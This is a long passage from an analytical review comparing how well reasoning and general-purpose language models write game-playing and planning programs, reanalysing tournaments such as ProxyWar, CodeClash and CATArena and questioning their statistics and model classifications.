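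Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, had Qwen3.8-27B play 31 video-game tasks directly and also write programs to play them. The games kept running while the model was thinking. It achieved 26.5% of the task goals on average when it played directly and 32.3% when it wrote programs. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 13.2 percentage points, so the programs' advantage could be due to chance. The scoring also favored the programs, because the model could revise each one over as many as eight one-minute trials and only the best trial counted, while each direct score came from a single three-minute session.

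## Tournaments between programs written without seeing opponents

In the ProxyWar tournaments, programs by reasoning models won 31.6% of their matches on average, and programs by general-purpose models won 28.6%. A gap this small could easily be due to chance, and most of it disappears without the oldest general-purpose models. Long and colleagues also found that most reasoning models had a smaller lead when they wrote programs. In a second tournament, programs by four leading models of 2025 competed with programs by graduate students. The students' programs took the top five places, and the reasoning models' results differed enormously.

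### How ProxyWar works

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models released between September 2024 and June 2025. They classed eight as general-purpose, six as "reasoning-enhanced" and four as "code-specialized", meaning that their makers had trained them mainly for programming. The study reports results for nine games:

- four one-player puzzles: Sudoku, mazes, 2048 and the Tower of Hanoi
- four two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and a two-player version of Snake
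- limit Texas hold'em

The prompt asks for a program that can beat a variety of opponents. Each program then goes through four layers of tests and can be repaired up to three times. The first layer checks that the Python code is valid and has the required structure, and the second checks that the program returns legal moves. The third tests whether it can play several moves in a row and handle special situations, such as a poker player betting everything. The last tests response times and unusual inputs, such as a position with no legal moves.

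Each model wrote 45 programs, one for each game in each of five rounds. In two-player games, each pair of programs played each other from both seats. In one-player puzzles, the programs attempted the same puzzles, and the rating system treated the better result as a win.

### Results by group and by game

The table shows average tournament places, where 1 is best and 18 is worst. The group figures are calculated from the published averages for each model.

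| Game | General-purpose | Reasoning | Code-specialized | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 10.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Maze | 7.5 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| 2048 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 12.2 |
| Connect Four | 8.8 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Reversi | 10.1 | 7.7 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
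| Snake | 10.0 | 7.1 | 12.5 | 10.2 | 6.6 |
| Texas hold'em | 10.7 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| All nine | 9.4 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

The reasoning group ranked two to three places above the general-purpose group in Sudoku, Reversi, Snake and hold'em, and about as far below it in mazes. The two groups ranked nearly the same in the other four games. The code-specialized models came last in seven of the nine games and won 23.6% of their matches.

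Win rates varied far more within each group than between the group averages. They ranged from 19.7% (Magistral Small) to 39.6% (R1) among the reasoning models, and from 21.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 35.9% (V3) among the general-purpose ones. Peng and colleagues do not test whether the groups differ significantly. In a standard calculation from their figures, the reasoning group's average win rate is 3 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 12. The interval is wide mainly because the groups contain only six and eight models, so the thousands of matches per model do little to narrow it.

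Broken code made strategies hard to compare in PUZZLEPLEX, but it does not explain the ProxyWar result, because general-purpose and reasoning models produced working programs at similar rates. About 95% of the programs in each group qualified for the tournament, and both groups needed slightly under half a repair per program on average. The general-purpose models' first drafts passed an average of 92.5% of the tests, and the reasoning models' first drafts passed 91.0%.

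### Which models count as reasoning models

Peng and colleagues' classification is doubtful for at least three models. They call Gemini 2.5 Flash a general-purpose model in their text but list it as a reasoning model in their tables. They class Codex-Mini as code-specialized, although OpenAI's documentation page *codex-mini-latest* describes it as a fast reasoning model made by training o4-mini further.

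Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the best average place of all 18 models, is classed as a reasoning model but may have written its programs without extended reasoning. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 4*, it can either answer almost instantly or reason at length first. Peng and colleagues used it through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's guide, *Reasoning Tokens*, explains that Anthropic's models reason only if the request turns reasoning on. The study does not report its reasoning settings.

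The next table shows how the comparison changes if one of these models moves to another group, or if the general-purpose group includes only models from March and April 2025.

| Grouping | Win rate, reasoning | Win rate, general-purpose | Average place, reasoning | Average place, general-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study's tables | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as general-purpose | 32.8% | 28.2% | 8.3 | 9.3 |
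| Codex-Mini as reasoning | 31.5% | 28.6% | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet as general-purpose | 31.6% | 28.8% | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Only newer general-purpose models | 31.6% | 30.8% | 8.3 | 8.4 |

Moving Claude 4 Sonnet to the other group removes the reasoning models' lead in average place. Leaving out the four oldest general-purpose models removes most of the lead in both measures. The reasoning models are about three months newer on average, so their small advantage may come from general progress. But release date does not fully explain the results. The reasoning model o3-mini, from January 2025, came second in both measures. Magistral Small, from June, did poorly, though it is also much smaller than most of the other models.

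### The DeepSeek pair

R1 and V3 are a matched pair, so they give a cleaner comparison. R1 won 39.6% of its matches, the highest rate of any model, and V3 won 35.9%. But V3 had the better average place, 6.9 compared with 7.9 for R1. R1 placed higher in five games and V3 in four, though in Connect Four they were practically equal.

The two measures conflict because they weight the results differently. The win rate combines all matches, so games with more matches count for more, and a draw counts the same as a loss. The average place gives every game equal weight. It also seems to count programs that failed to qualify as finishing last, since Mercury-Coder had ten programs that never competed and its average place was exactly 18 in two games with five rounds each. These failures probably don't affect the win rate, because a program that never plays cannot lose a match.

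Four of R1's 45 programs failed to qualify, while all of V3's qualified. These failures could explain R1's poor average in the Tower of Hanoi, but they cannot fully explain its result in mazes. Even if three of R1's five maze programs had failed to qualify and been ranked last, the other two would have had an average rank of 7.5, still worse than V3's 4.4.

With only five programs from each model per game, most of the gaps between the two models could be due to chance. If each program finished in a random place from 1 to 18, the difference between the two models' average places would have a standard deviation of about 3.3. By that rough standard, only V3's lead of 9.4 places in mazes is clearly too large to be luck. Its lead of 6.2 in tic-tac-toe is borderline, and R1's lead of 4.6 in hold'em is too small to rule out luck. The places of programs by the same model probably vary less than random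 places would, so some of the smaller gaps may also be real.

V3's strongest results compared with R1 came in mazes, tic-tac-toe and the Tower of Hanoi, which all have standard solutions. A breadth-first search, which explores every position one step away, then every position two steps away and so on, finds the shortest way out of a maze. Searching every possible sequence of moves solves tic-tac-toe. Here too, reasoning may matter less when a model can recall an algorithm, although R1 was best at Sudoku, which also has a standard solution.

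Other pairs of models from the same maker also differ by a generation. Claude 4 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both measures, and Qwen3-235B did better than Qwen2.5-72B. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a better average placement than Gemini 2.0 Flash but a lower win rate.

### Simple programs and clever ones

Peng and colleagues print code for only one game, Sudoku. R1's program fills the first empty cell with a digit that the rules allow, moves to the next, and backs up to try another digit when it gets stuck. GPT-4.1's program adds two textbook heuristics. It starts with the cells that have the fewest possible digits, and in each cell it first tries the digit that leaves the most options for other cells. These heuristics should lead to fewer dead ends, but the program ran about 28 times slower than R1's. R1's average place in Sudoku was 1.4 and GPT-4.1's was 14.8.

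Peng and colleagues blame the extra bookkeeping, which is slow in Python. Their condensed listing suggests another reason. GPT-4.1's program sorts the cells only once, at the start, but filling a cell changes how many digits are possible in others, so the sorting takes time and gives only part of the benefit. V3, a general-purpose model, came close behind R1 in Sudoku with an average place of 3.4, so reasoning models are not the only ones that can keep a program simple when that works better.

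Most of the programs used little of their allotted time. GPT-4.1's were the slowest on average, at 0.3 seconds per move, less than 1% of the 45 seconds allowed. Using the full 45 seconds would allow 150 times as much computation, enough for even a simple search to look two or three moves further ahead in Connect Four. The average includes easy puzzles, so some of the Connect Four programs may have used more than 0.3 seconds. Still, a program that kept searching until shortly before the deadline would probably have had an advantage.

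### Passing the tests and winning

Six models each got all 45 of their programs into the tournaments, but their win rates ranged from 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38.8% for o3-mini. R1's programs won most often, although its first drafts passed only 87.9% of the tests, a lower share than the first drafts of 14 other models.

Peng and colleagues argue that test results fail to predict competitive results. They report a rank correlation of only 0.23 between the two, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The averages in their tables show a stronger relation, with the share of tests passed by a model's first drafts having a rank correlation of about 0.45 with its win rate and about 0.6 with its average place. Their lower figure may come from comparing results game by game, where chance matters more. They also say that o3-mini passed the most tests but ranked only in the middle,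 although it came second in both measures. Tests are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to which model writes better players.

Model rankings in hold'em also correlated only weakly (0.28) with those in full-information games. Peng and colleagues attribute R1's success at hold'em to reasoning about probabilities and opponents, but they do not show the poker programs it wrote, and hold'em was the only game with hidden cards.

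### Models against graduate students

The second tournament required much larger programs. In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025), Danassis and Goel used an assignment from a postgraduate course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Each program runs a delivery company with two vehicles and competes with one other company for 50 deliveries. The deliveries are auctioned one at a time. Both companies name a price in secret, and the lower bid wins the job at that price. After the auctions, each company plans routes for the deliveries it won. The program with the higher profit wins the match.

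Suppose a company's lorry will already pass a parcel's pickup point and destination, so carrying the parcel would cost only 10 francs more. The rival has no vehicle nearby and would spend 150. If the company bids 10, it wins the job but earns nothing. If it bids 149 and the rival bids its true cost, it earns 139. But the rival may bid 100, taking a loss to win the job, because a lorry in that area would make later deliveries cheaper. A good program therefore has to plan routes well enough to know its own costs, estimate the rival's costs, and judge how much winning a job now would save on later ones.

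Students wrote 12 of the 57 programs in 2020, before ChatGPT, and members of an EPFL laboratory wrote five simple baselines. GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs each, two for each of five prompting methods. Danassis and Goel ran 12 tournaments on four maps. Every pair of programs met twice in each tournament, swapping companies between matches, for a total of 38,304 matches.

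The averages below are calculated from each program's published results. The last column shows how many programs finished above a baseline, which estimates the average cost of ten random deliveries and bids that amount for every job.

| Author | Programs | Average win rate | Best place | Above the fixed-bid baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 | 72.8% | 1st | 8 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 10 | 67.4% | 6th | 6 |
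| EPFL baselines | 5 | 58.5% | 14th | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 36.8% | 21st | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 33.1% | 22nd | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 31.1% | 17th | 1 |

Student programs took the first five places, and 33 of the 40 model-written programs finished below the fixed-bid baseline. Sixteen finished below an even simpler baseline, which uses only one of its two vehicles and delivers one parcel at a time. The best student program won 96.6% of its matches, and the best model-written program, by GPT-5, won 85.2%.

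The tournament cannot show whether reasoning helps, because at least three of the four models used it. GPT-5 Thinking and R1 are reasoning models. Users cannot turn reasoning off on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Google documentation quoted in longform.social's *Gemini Hidden Reasoning*. The software company Databricks lists Claude Opus 4.1 as a hybrid that can answer with or without extended reasoning, and Danassis and Goel do not report which mode they used. GPT-5's programs won more than twice as often as R1's, so the label "reasoning model" predicts little about how well a model's programs will do. R1 had the highest win rate in ProxyWar, though in a different set of games and against older models.

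### How fair the comparison was

The comparison favored the students, who had two or three weeks and whose 12 programs were not a typical sample of the class. Eight were the last ones left in the course's own tournament, and Danassis and Goel chose the other four because they had done well against the baselines. On average, GPT-5's programs were only about five percentage points behind this selected group.

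Other conditions favoured the models. Danassis and Goel sent error messages back to each model until they could find no more bugs in its program. Some models failed to fix the same bug after 5 to 15 attempts, so the researchers discarded the program and started again. Common faults included exceeding the time limit, overloading a vehicle and failing to deliver parcels the company had won. The students' programs got no such help, and any program that crashed lost the match. The fourth-placed student program crashed 69 times, which could account for up to two thirds of its 105 losses.

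A single program is also weak evidence of how well a model writes them. Two programs by the same model with the same kind of prompt differed by 21 percentage points in win rate on average. With the same prompt, R1 wrote one program that won 70.9% of its matches and another that won 11.9%. Someone who tried each model once could easily have concluded that R1 was better than GPT-5. GPT-5's lead over the other three models is too large to be luck, since it holds across ten programs, but the order of those three is uncertain.

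### Advice that made programs worse

Programs often did worse after the models were asked to improve them. With the first author's prompt, the four models' programs won 53% of their matches on average. Danassis and Goel then had GPT-5 suggest improvements to the programs, and each model revised its own. The revised programs won only 28%, with Gemini's falling from 59% to 7%. In another version, the models saw how their programs had scored against copies of themselves and could make changes. The average fell to 46%, although GPT-5's own programs improved from 71% to 76%.

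Danassis and Goel also gave the winning student's code to GPT-5 Pro and asked it to make any changes needed to win. The new program came tenth, averaging 89.7 wins per tournament compared with the original's 108.2. GPT-5 Pro had only the code and a description of the task, so it could not run test matches to check whether its changes made the program worse. In *CodeClash* (2025), models could test their programs and revise them between rounds, but the best model still did not win a single round against an expert's program.

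Some of the weakness appeared before any bidding, in a preliminary test where the models had to write programs that planned deliveries with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* relies on a *heuristic function*, code that estimates how far a state is from the goal. Textbooks warn that the estimate must never be too high, or the search may reject the best route. Danassis and Goel stressed this requirement several times in the prompt, but of the four models, only GPT-5 met it in its first program. R1 eventually wrote the best heuristic function. It estimated the remaining distance more closely than the others did, so R1's program ran about ten times faster than those of GPT-5 and Claude.

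On a version with several vehicles but no auction, the programs earned between 19% more and 194% less profit than a simple template program. Some used only one vehicle. All four models correctly solved the simplest version, in which the program decides whether a single vehicle should accept each job it comes across.

### More effort and newer systems

Neither tournament varied the reasoning effort of a single model. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) did, but on a related task in which models write game software instead of programs that play games. It ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 47 tasks at three effort levels, letting the model use tools and work through many steps.

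| Effort | Tasks completed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 of 47 | 37,699 |
| High | 19 of 47 | 138,232 |
| Maximum | 18 of 47 | 189,210 |

The improvement from low to high effort is probably too large to be chance. Maximum effort passed more of the individual checks but completed one task fewer, so the last 51,000 tokens per task made little difference. This is good evidence that reasoning helps a model write working software, but weaker evidence about strategy, because a game can work correctly even if its computer player is weak.

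The students have probably lost their lead over the models. The strongest evidence comes from AtCoder, a Japanese programming competition whose heuristic contests score programs by how well they solve an optimisation problem. An OpenAI system came second in the 2025 heuristic final. Later, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular four-hour heuristic contest against 804 people. It combined several leading models with a lot of computation and found an algorithm that did better than the organisers' intended solution.

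At the 2026 finals, an OpenAI system beat the human finalists in both the heuristic and the algorithm contests. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* quotes one competitor's guess that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's heuristic score. In the algorithm contest, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

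These contests test the route-planning part of the students' assignment more directly than the bidding part, because an AtCoder program is scored on a fixed problem and doesn't have to predict rivals' bids. The winning systems also ran many trials before submitting, whereas the models in ProxyWar and the student tournament received little feedback beyond error messages.

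## Tournaments in which models revise their programs after each round

Reasoning models have no clear advantage in contests where models can study their match results and rewrite their programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won *CodeClash*, the largest of these contests, and may have done so without extended reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models GPT-5 and o3 finished close behind. In a smaller contest, models often made their programs worse by revising them.

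### What match results add

In ProxyWar, models could repair programs that failed a test, but a program that ran properly and played badly entered the tournament unchanged. A model that sees match results can also try to fix bad play. Suppose its program for a snake game loses 600 of 1,000 games. The model first has to find out why, for instance by counting how often its snake starved, hit a wall or ran into the opponent. It then has to change the code to address the most common cause and check that the new version beats the old one.

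Checking a revision is easy, because a single command can run the hundreds of games needed to detect a small improvement. Long reasoning may help a model find the cause of a problem and choose a fix, but the model still has to test the revision.

### Eight models in six games

*CodeClash* matched each of eight models against every other. Each pair played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in each of six games, for 1,680 tournaments in total. In BattleSnake, snakes compete for food and space on a grid. In Core War, programs fight inside a shared computer memory. Halite is a contest to conquer territory, RoboCode is a tank duel, and RobotRumble is a battle between teams of robots. The sixth game is two-player no-limit hold'em poker.

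Each model starts with a simple working program, the game's documentation and the software for running matches. Before every round, it can run up to 30 computer commands and must write an explanation before each one. The two programs then play each other, usually 1,000 times, and the one that wins more games wins the round. Both models receive the logs but cannot see each other's code. The models keep nothing from earlier rounds except what they have saved in their files.

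The table gives Elo ratings based on tournaments won. The second column shows whether each model reasoned at length.

| Model | Reasoning | BattleSnake | Core War | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not stated | 1470 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 | 1361 | 1423 | 1389 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 1339 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 | 1409 | 1293 | 1360 |
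| o3 | yes | 1357 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 | 1338 | 1309 | 1343 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not stated | 1253 | 1339 | 1111 | 1233 | 1033 | 1361 | 1223 |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 1369 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 | 1217 | 1092 | 1200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 1115 | 1043 | 1186 | 978 | 1315 | 1044 | 1125 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | yes | 833 | 1170 | 824 | 886 | 1033 | 1016 | 1004 |
| Qwen3-Coder | no | 860 | 929 | 784 | 945 | 890 | 1057 | 952 |

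Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 29 points overall, which gives it an expected score of only 54% against GPT-5. When the researchers resampled the tournaments, Sonnet 4.5 came first in 84% to 90% of the samples, depending on the method. The order changes from game to game. GPT-5 leads Sonnet 4.5 by 351 points in poker and trails it by 442 in Core War.

### What the ratings can show about reasoning

The appendix of *CodeClash* names the models but not their reasoning settings, so the second column is based on the settings each model offered. Users could not turn reasoning off on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 as a reasoning model, while Qwen3-Coder has no reasoning mode. The two Claude models, like the one in ProxyWar, used extended reasoning only on request. The appendix's sample configuration for Claude Sonnet 4 lists only the model's name, so both probably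 ran without it.

The result depends heavily on whether the Claude models ran with extended reasoning, which is unreported. If they did not, the five reasoning models average 1,206 points and the other three average 1,188, which is practically a tie. If they did, the seven reasoning models average 1,235 points, and Qwen3-Coder, the only other model, has 952.

Even with known settings, the study could not isolate the effect of reasoning, because it has no matched pair of models and runs no model at two effort levels. Ratings vary widely within the reasoning group. GPT-5 is rated 356 points above Grok Code Fast 1, which gives it an expected score of 89% against that model. Newer models also do better, with Sonnet 4.5 rated 166 points above Sonnet 4.

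The researchers also found no link between win rates and visible habits such as the length of a model's written explanations or the number of files it changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 100 words before each command and o3 only 19, but OpenAI hides most of what o3 writes while reasoning.

All eight models date from 2025. The version of *CodeClash* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 still covers only eight models and 1,680 tournaments, so it cannot show how well the leading models of late 2026 revise their programs.

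### Recovering from a defeat

Models won much less often after a loss. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. The figures for o3 were 65% and 26%. After five losses in a row, Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model did so less than 10% of the time. The researchers conclude that models struggle to reconsider a strategy that has failed.

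These figures alone do not prove that, because a model that never changed its program could have a record close to Sonnet 4.5's. If it won 90% of rounds against three quarters of its opponents and 10% against the rest, it would win 70% of its rounds overall. But most of its losses would be to the stronger opponents, so it would win only 30% of rounds after a loss, and about 10% after five losses in a row. Such lopsided results are likely in this contest, because a program that wins 52% of single games will win about 90% of rounds of 1,000 games. Comebacks would also be rare if two models improved equally fast.

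The models' actual edits are better evidence. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, read the record of each round and answered three questions about it. On a sample of 100 records, it agreed with the majority of three human readers 88% to 94% of the time.

Most models usually made changes that nothing they had seen in the logs or in their own tests could justify. This happened in more than 65% of rounds for every model except the two Claudes, and in almost 80% for o3. Many models read only the first lines of a log, which cannot show how a game ended. Unsupported changes can still be good, because a model may add a standard technique it already knows. That could be how o3 came third.

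Sonnet 4.5 gave an unfounded reason for a defeat in 17% of rounds on average and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds. This measure disadvantages models that explain themselves at length, because a model that writes 19 words per command makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, either by playing games or by running smaller checks on the code. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the reasoning models, did so in only about 20% of rounds, so they usually entered the next round with untested code, although the prompt suggested trying out different versions.

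Access to the opponent's code made little difference. In an extra experiment, three models received a copy of their opponent's previous program before each round. GPT-5 looked at it in 13% of rounds, and its share of rounds won rose by eight percentage points to 75%. Sonnet 4.5 looked in 99% of rounds, and its share fell by two points to 53%. With ten tournaments per pair, changes this small could be due to chance. The paper's main text lists the game as Core War, but the appendix lists it as Halite. Halite fits the results better because GPT-5 was already stronger than Sonnet 4.5 in that game.

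### Models against human programmers

The abstract of *CodeClash* states that top models lose every round against expert human programmers, but this claim is based on one model playing one game against one human-written program. Sonnet 4.5, the best model at RobotRumble, played ten tournaments against gigachad, the highest-ranked RobotRumble program with public code. Sonnet 4.5 could revise its program after every round, while gigachad never changed. Sonnet 4.5 lost all 150 rounds and won none of the 37,500 games in them.

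A second comparison seems to contradict this. The researchers ranked 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War by having all the programs within each game play each other. A model starts with the code of the weakest program and faces the others from weakest to strongest. It plays seven rounds against each opponent and moves up if it wins at least three, including the last. Its score is the rank of the strongest opponent it beat in the best of five attempts.

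| Model | RobotRumble, of 58 | Core War, of 264 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 205 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 260 |

If rank 1 is the weakest program, GPT-5 mini beat nearly all the human programmers, and Sonnet 4.5 did worst of the three. If rank 1 is the strongest, GPT-5 mini beat only the two weakest RobotRumble programs and the five weakest Core War programs, while Sonnet 4.5 beat 16 in RobotRumble and 60 in Core War.

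The appendix supports both readings. It says the ranking runs from weakest to strongest, and it treats slightly higher numbers as slightly better results. But it also calls the results broadly consistent with the main ratings, which is true only if lower numbers are better. In that case, the Core War order matches the main ratings exactly, and the RobotRumble order differs only by swapping GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have similar main ratings. The ranks therefore probably count from the strongest program. Until the researchers clarify this, the ladder is not evidence that GPT-5 mini can match expert programmers.

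### Separating the first draft from later improvement

A model can win such a tournament by writing a strong first program or by improving a weak one. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures these two abilities separately. Six models used the same basic tools to write programs for Gomoku, Texas hold'em, bridge and chess. After each of the first three rounds, the models received the match logs, the rankings and every rival's code, and could revise their own programs.

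The first-round score is a program's average result against the other models' first programs, from 0 to 1. To measure improvement, the researchers also score each version against all the versions that any model wrote in any round. A model's score therefore does not fall merely because its rivals improved. They then fit a straight line to these scores and take its slope:

slope = Σ (n − n̄)(Gₙ − Ḡ) / Σ (n − n̄)²

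where Gₙ is the score of the version from round n, and n̄ and Ḡ are the averages over all rounds. If a model scores 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.65 in four rounds, the slope is 0.07, an average gain of seven percentage points per round. The slope uses all four scores, so a single broken version affects it less than it would affect a comparison of just the first and last.

The next table ranks the models by the published scores. The first number in each cell is the model's rank in the first round, and the second is its rank by improvement. An equals sign marks a tie.

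| Model | Reasoning | Gomoku | Hold'em | Bridge | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | not stated | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | no | 2 / 6 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 2= / 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 5 / 1 | 5= / 3 | 1 / 5 | 2= / 4 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 3 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 6 | 5 / 2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | not stated | 4 / 5 | 4 / 6 | 5 / 2 | 2= / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | probably not | 6 / 3 | 5= / 5 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 1 |

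Qwen3-Coder, a non-reasoning model, had an average first-round place of 2.5, ahead of the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.6 and GPT-5 at 3.8. The two reasoning models ranked somewhat higher for improvement, at 3.3 and 3.5 compared with 4.5 for Qwen3-Coder. This could help explain why Qwen3-Coder came last in the 15-round tournaments of *CodeClash*, but two reasoning models and four games are too few to establish it.

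The appendix on model versions gives no reasoning settings. When Claude 4 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3.1 failed three times in a row to produce code, the researchers replaced it with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3, so some results under one name may come from two models. DeepSeek's first chess program failed on every move and its score stayed at zero, but DeepSeek still ranked first for improvement in chess because the other five models got worse.

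### How separate the two abilities are

Fu and colleagues report only a weak link between first-round strength and improvement. In the published scores, the rank correlation between the two ranges from about −0.6 in chess to 0.55 in hold'em. They conclude that improving a program is a distinct ability from writing a good first one.

The way these measures are calculated could produce part of this pattern. If a model happens to write an unusually good first program, its high first-round score raises the start of its line, which lowers the slope. A strong first program also leaves less room for improvement.

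Luck matters a great deal here because the main results follow only one sequence of programs per model. The researchers repeated the first two rounds four times and reported that most models' places varied by less than one rank. But in their first-round figures for six models in four games, the standard deviation is above one rank in 15 of 24 cases. Placing six models at random would give a standard deviation of about 1.5. In Gomoku, four of the six models varied about that much or more, so the first-round order in that game means little.

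### When revision makes a program worse

All five models with a working chess program got worse over the four rounds, by 4 to 21 percentage points per round. Fu and colleagues suggest that chess is too complex for models to learn much from the feedback. Another possible cause is that a program forfeits the game as soon as it makes an error, so one new bug can cancel out any improvement in strategy. Models could avoid most such losses by playing each new version against the old one and keeping the winner.

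To test which kind of feedback helped, the researchers also compared each model's first Gomoku program with two second versions, one written using only the match logs and the other using both the logs and rivals' code.

| Model | First program | Revised with logs only | Revised with logs and rivals' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
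| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Only Gemini improved when given the logs alone, and only Claude improved when given everything. Both kinds of revision lowered the average. Each figure comes from a single program, so the results for individual models are unreliable, but the overall decline is consistent with the student tournament described earlier, in which programs also tended to get worse when models tried to improve them.

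Feedback sometimes leads to a sensible change. In one hold'em contest, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code learned from the tournament report that it had won 10 matches while two rivals had won 35 and 30. It read both rivals' programs, then added code that estimates how aggressively its opponents bet. The new program rates its hand up to 20% higher when opponents bet cautiously. Doubao and DeepSeek instead dropped their own hold'em strategies after the first round and copied a rival's.

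### Changing the rules

Fu and colleagues also changed the rules so that models could not rely on well-known strategies. In hold'em, for example, they removed some cards and reversed the ranking of hands. Reasoning models should gain from such changes if reasoning matters most when a model has to devise a method instead of recalling one.

GPT-5's first-round score in hold'em rose from 0.16 to 0.87 under the altered rules, while Claude's fell from 0.58 to 0.13. GPT-5's score rose partly because the programs of Doubao and Qwen3-Coder failed on more than 90% of their actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in the altered chess, but its program for the altered Gomoku failed on every action, as did GPT-5's for the altered bridge. The altered games therefore mainly show which models still produced working code under unfamiliar rules, and reasoning models did not do so consistently.

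### Poker programs in three contests

Both contests include hold'em, as does a third, *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues. Models refine a poker program in five stages, and the finished programs play at tables of six. The researchers averaged results over several trials to reduce the effect of luck. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The leading models' programs mostly played a balanced or aggressive game, while the weaker models' programs were more defensive.

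Claude 4 Sonnet also wrote the best first program and improved the most in Fu and colleagues' hold'em contest, where several programs share a table. *CodeClash* uses the poker software from Kumar and colleagues but seats only two players. Claude 4 Sonnet came fifth there, and OpenAI's three reasoning models took the first three places. GPT-5's rating was 366 points higher than Claude's, which gives it an expected score of 89% against Claude.

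The number of players may explain the reversal. With two players, a program has to play most of its hands and cope with constant bluffing, whereas at a full table it can wait for good cards. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 could revise its program up to 14 times against the same opponent in *CodeClash*, compared with three times against a mixed field in Fu and colleagues' contest. Having the same programs play at both kinds of table would be an easy way to tell the two explanations apart.

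## Planning problems solved by model-written code

Reasoning models write better planning code than general-purpose models when every model gets the same number of attempts, but they can lose this advantage when their thinking time counts against a limit. In one study, programs by DeepSeek-R1 solved 373 of 720 planning tasks, while programs by the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3 solved 283. In another, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini at high effort solved none of 400 tasks when each attempt was limited to one minute, while the general-purpose GPT-4.1 solved 281. Planning tasks have no opponents, so a model's score does not depend on how good other models' programs are, as it would in a tournament.

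### A small planning problem

*Classical planning* means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, when every action has a predictable result. Researchers usually describe these problems in a formal language called PDDL. One file defines the *domain*, which is the kinds of objects and the possible actions, and another defines the task, which is the particular objects, starting state and goal.

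In the Blocksworld domain, a robot hand rearranges blocks. The hand can grab a block with nothing on top of it, and it can place the block it holds on the table or on another uncovered block. A state is a list of the facts that are true, such as "block C is on block A" and "the hand is empty". Suppose C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with C on the table, B on C, and A on B. The shortest plan has six actions: grab C, place it on the table, grab B, place it on C, grab A, and place it on B.

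A program can easily check any plan. It goes through the actions in order, confirms that each one is allowed, updates the facts, and tests whether the goal holds at the end. It would reject a plan that starts by grabbing A, because C is on top of A.

Finding a plan is harder because the number of possible arrangements grows rapidly with the number of blocks. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in about 59 million, and some competition tasks have more than 400 blocks. A search program therefore needs a heuristic function to estimate how close each state is to the goal.

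A crude heuristic counts the goal facts that are still false. A better one counts two actions, a grab and a placement, for every block that still has to move, and two more for a block that has to be set aside first. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic much like the better one. The table compares the two heuristics after each of two possible opening moves.

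| Opening move | Goal facts still false | Estimate from blocks to move | Actions really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B onto C | 2 | 8 | 8 |

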